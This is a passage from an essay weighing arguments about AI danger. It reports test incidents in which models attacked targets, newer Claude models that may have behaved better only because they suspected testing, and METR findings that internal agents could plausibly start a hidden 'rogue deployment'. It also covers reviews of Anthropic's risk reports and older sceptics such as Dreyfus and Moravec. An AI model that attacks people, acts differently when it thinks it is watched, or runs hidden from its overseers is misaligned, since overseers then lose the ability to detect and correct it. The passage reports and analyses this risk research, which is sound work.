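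A sceptic can object that developers had switched off the usual safeguards, that the models were following instructions to hack something, and that the models in the four cases had been told nothing was real. These conditions make the incidents poor evidence that AI systems seek power. The institute tested part of the objection by replaying the Mythos 5 scenario. When it told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, and that suspicion may be the only reason they behaved better.

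People also detected the problem in these incidents. None is known to have caused lasting harm, and investigators could reconstruct what the models had done. But Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases, a January incident that came to light only in August, and a system trying to hide would have been harder to find.

In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This conclusion covers only minimal deployments, and starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people look for it.

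In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's wishes was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review shows that outside reviewers could not find enough evidence that the safeguards would work, but it was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report, so it does not prove that they would fail.

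This is the year's most useful finding on danger as distinct from capability, and it doesn't fully support either side. It supports the sceptics about the July models, which were probably not about to cause a catastrophe. But that reassurance depends on the models' limited ability, so it won't hold as ability grows. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but also thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

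Someone who expects progress to slow can therefore take more comfort from METR's reviews than someone who expects it to double in speed. To keep the risk low with much more capable models, developers would need better evidence that the models will follow instructions, or that people can catch them when they don't. A slow-growing economy or a shortage of robots wouldn't provide that evidence.

### Which arguments from slow progress survive

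In 2015 Ng could see no realistic path from the AI research of the time to the disasters that Musk and Hawking feared. Researchers have since followed much of that path, at least for cyberattacks. Lighthill's complaint that AI worked on a table of coloured blocks but failed on larger problems doesn't fit today's systems, which can prove famous theorems and break into company networks. Claims that deep learning can't produce new knowledge, or will soon stop improving for lack of ideas, are no longer credible unless they include a specific ability and a date. The failed forecasts of the 1960s still show that confident researchers can be wrong, but much of today's case for concern rests on test results that those researchers didn't have.

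Dreyfus's observation that programs succeed quickly and then stall still holds in a narrower form. He thought that following rules would never give a machine a sense of what matters. Today's models learn from examples, and they still struggle most when they have to decide what is worth doing, as METR's researchers found when they read evaluations that models had designed. Naam's comparison of tests with real work shows the same delay between a demonstration and a reliable product that made early forecasts about self-driving cars so wrong. Waymo's taxis did eventually arrive, so this history supports later dates better than it supports "never".

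Slow adoption is still a good argument against sudden change in medicine, law and most of the economy. It no longer works as a general argument against danger, because hackers and AI laboratories can use AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The physical bottlenecks have also changed. Moravec blamed early failures on computers too weak to run an intelligent program. Now, shortages of computing power for experiments, real-world data and machines that can act in the physical world could slow AI.

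Williams groups the best remaining objections under "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability, but expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual than the concerned do. Williams is broadly sympathetic to this position, but he knows of no conclusive argument for it and thinks its supporters must allow for the possibility that the concerned are right.
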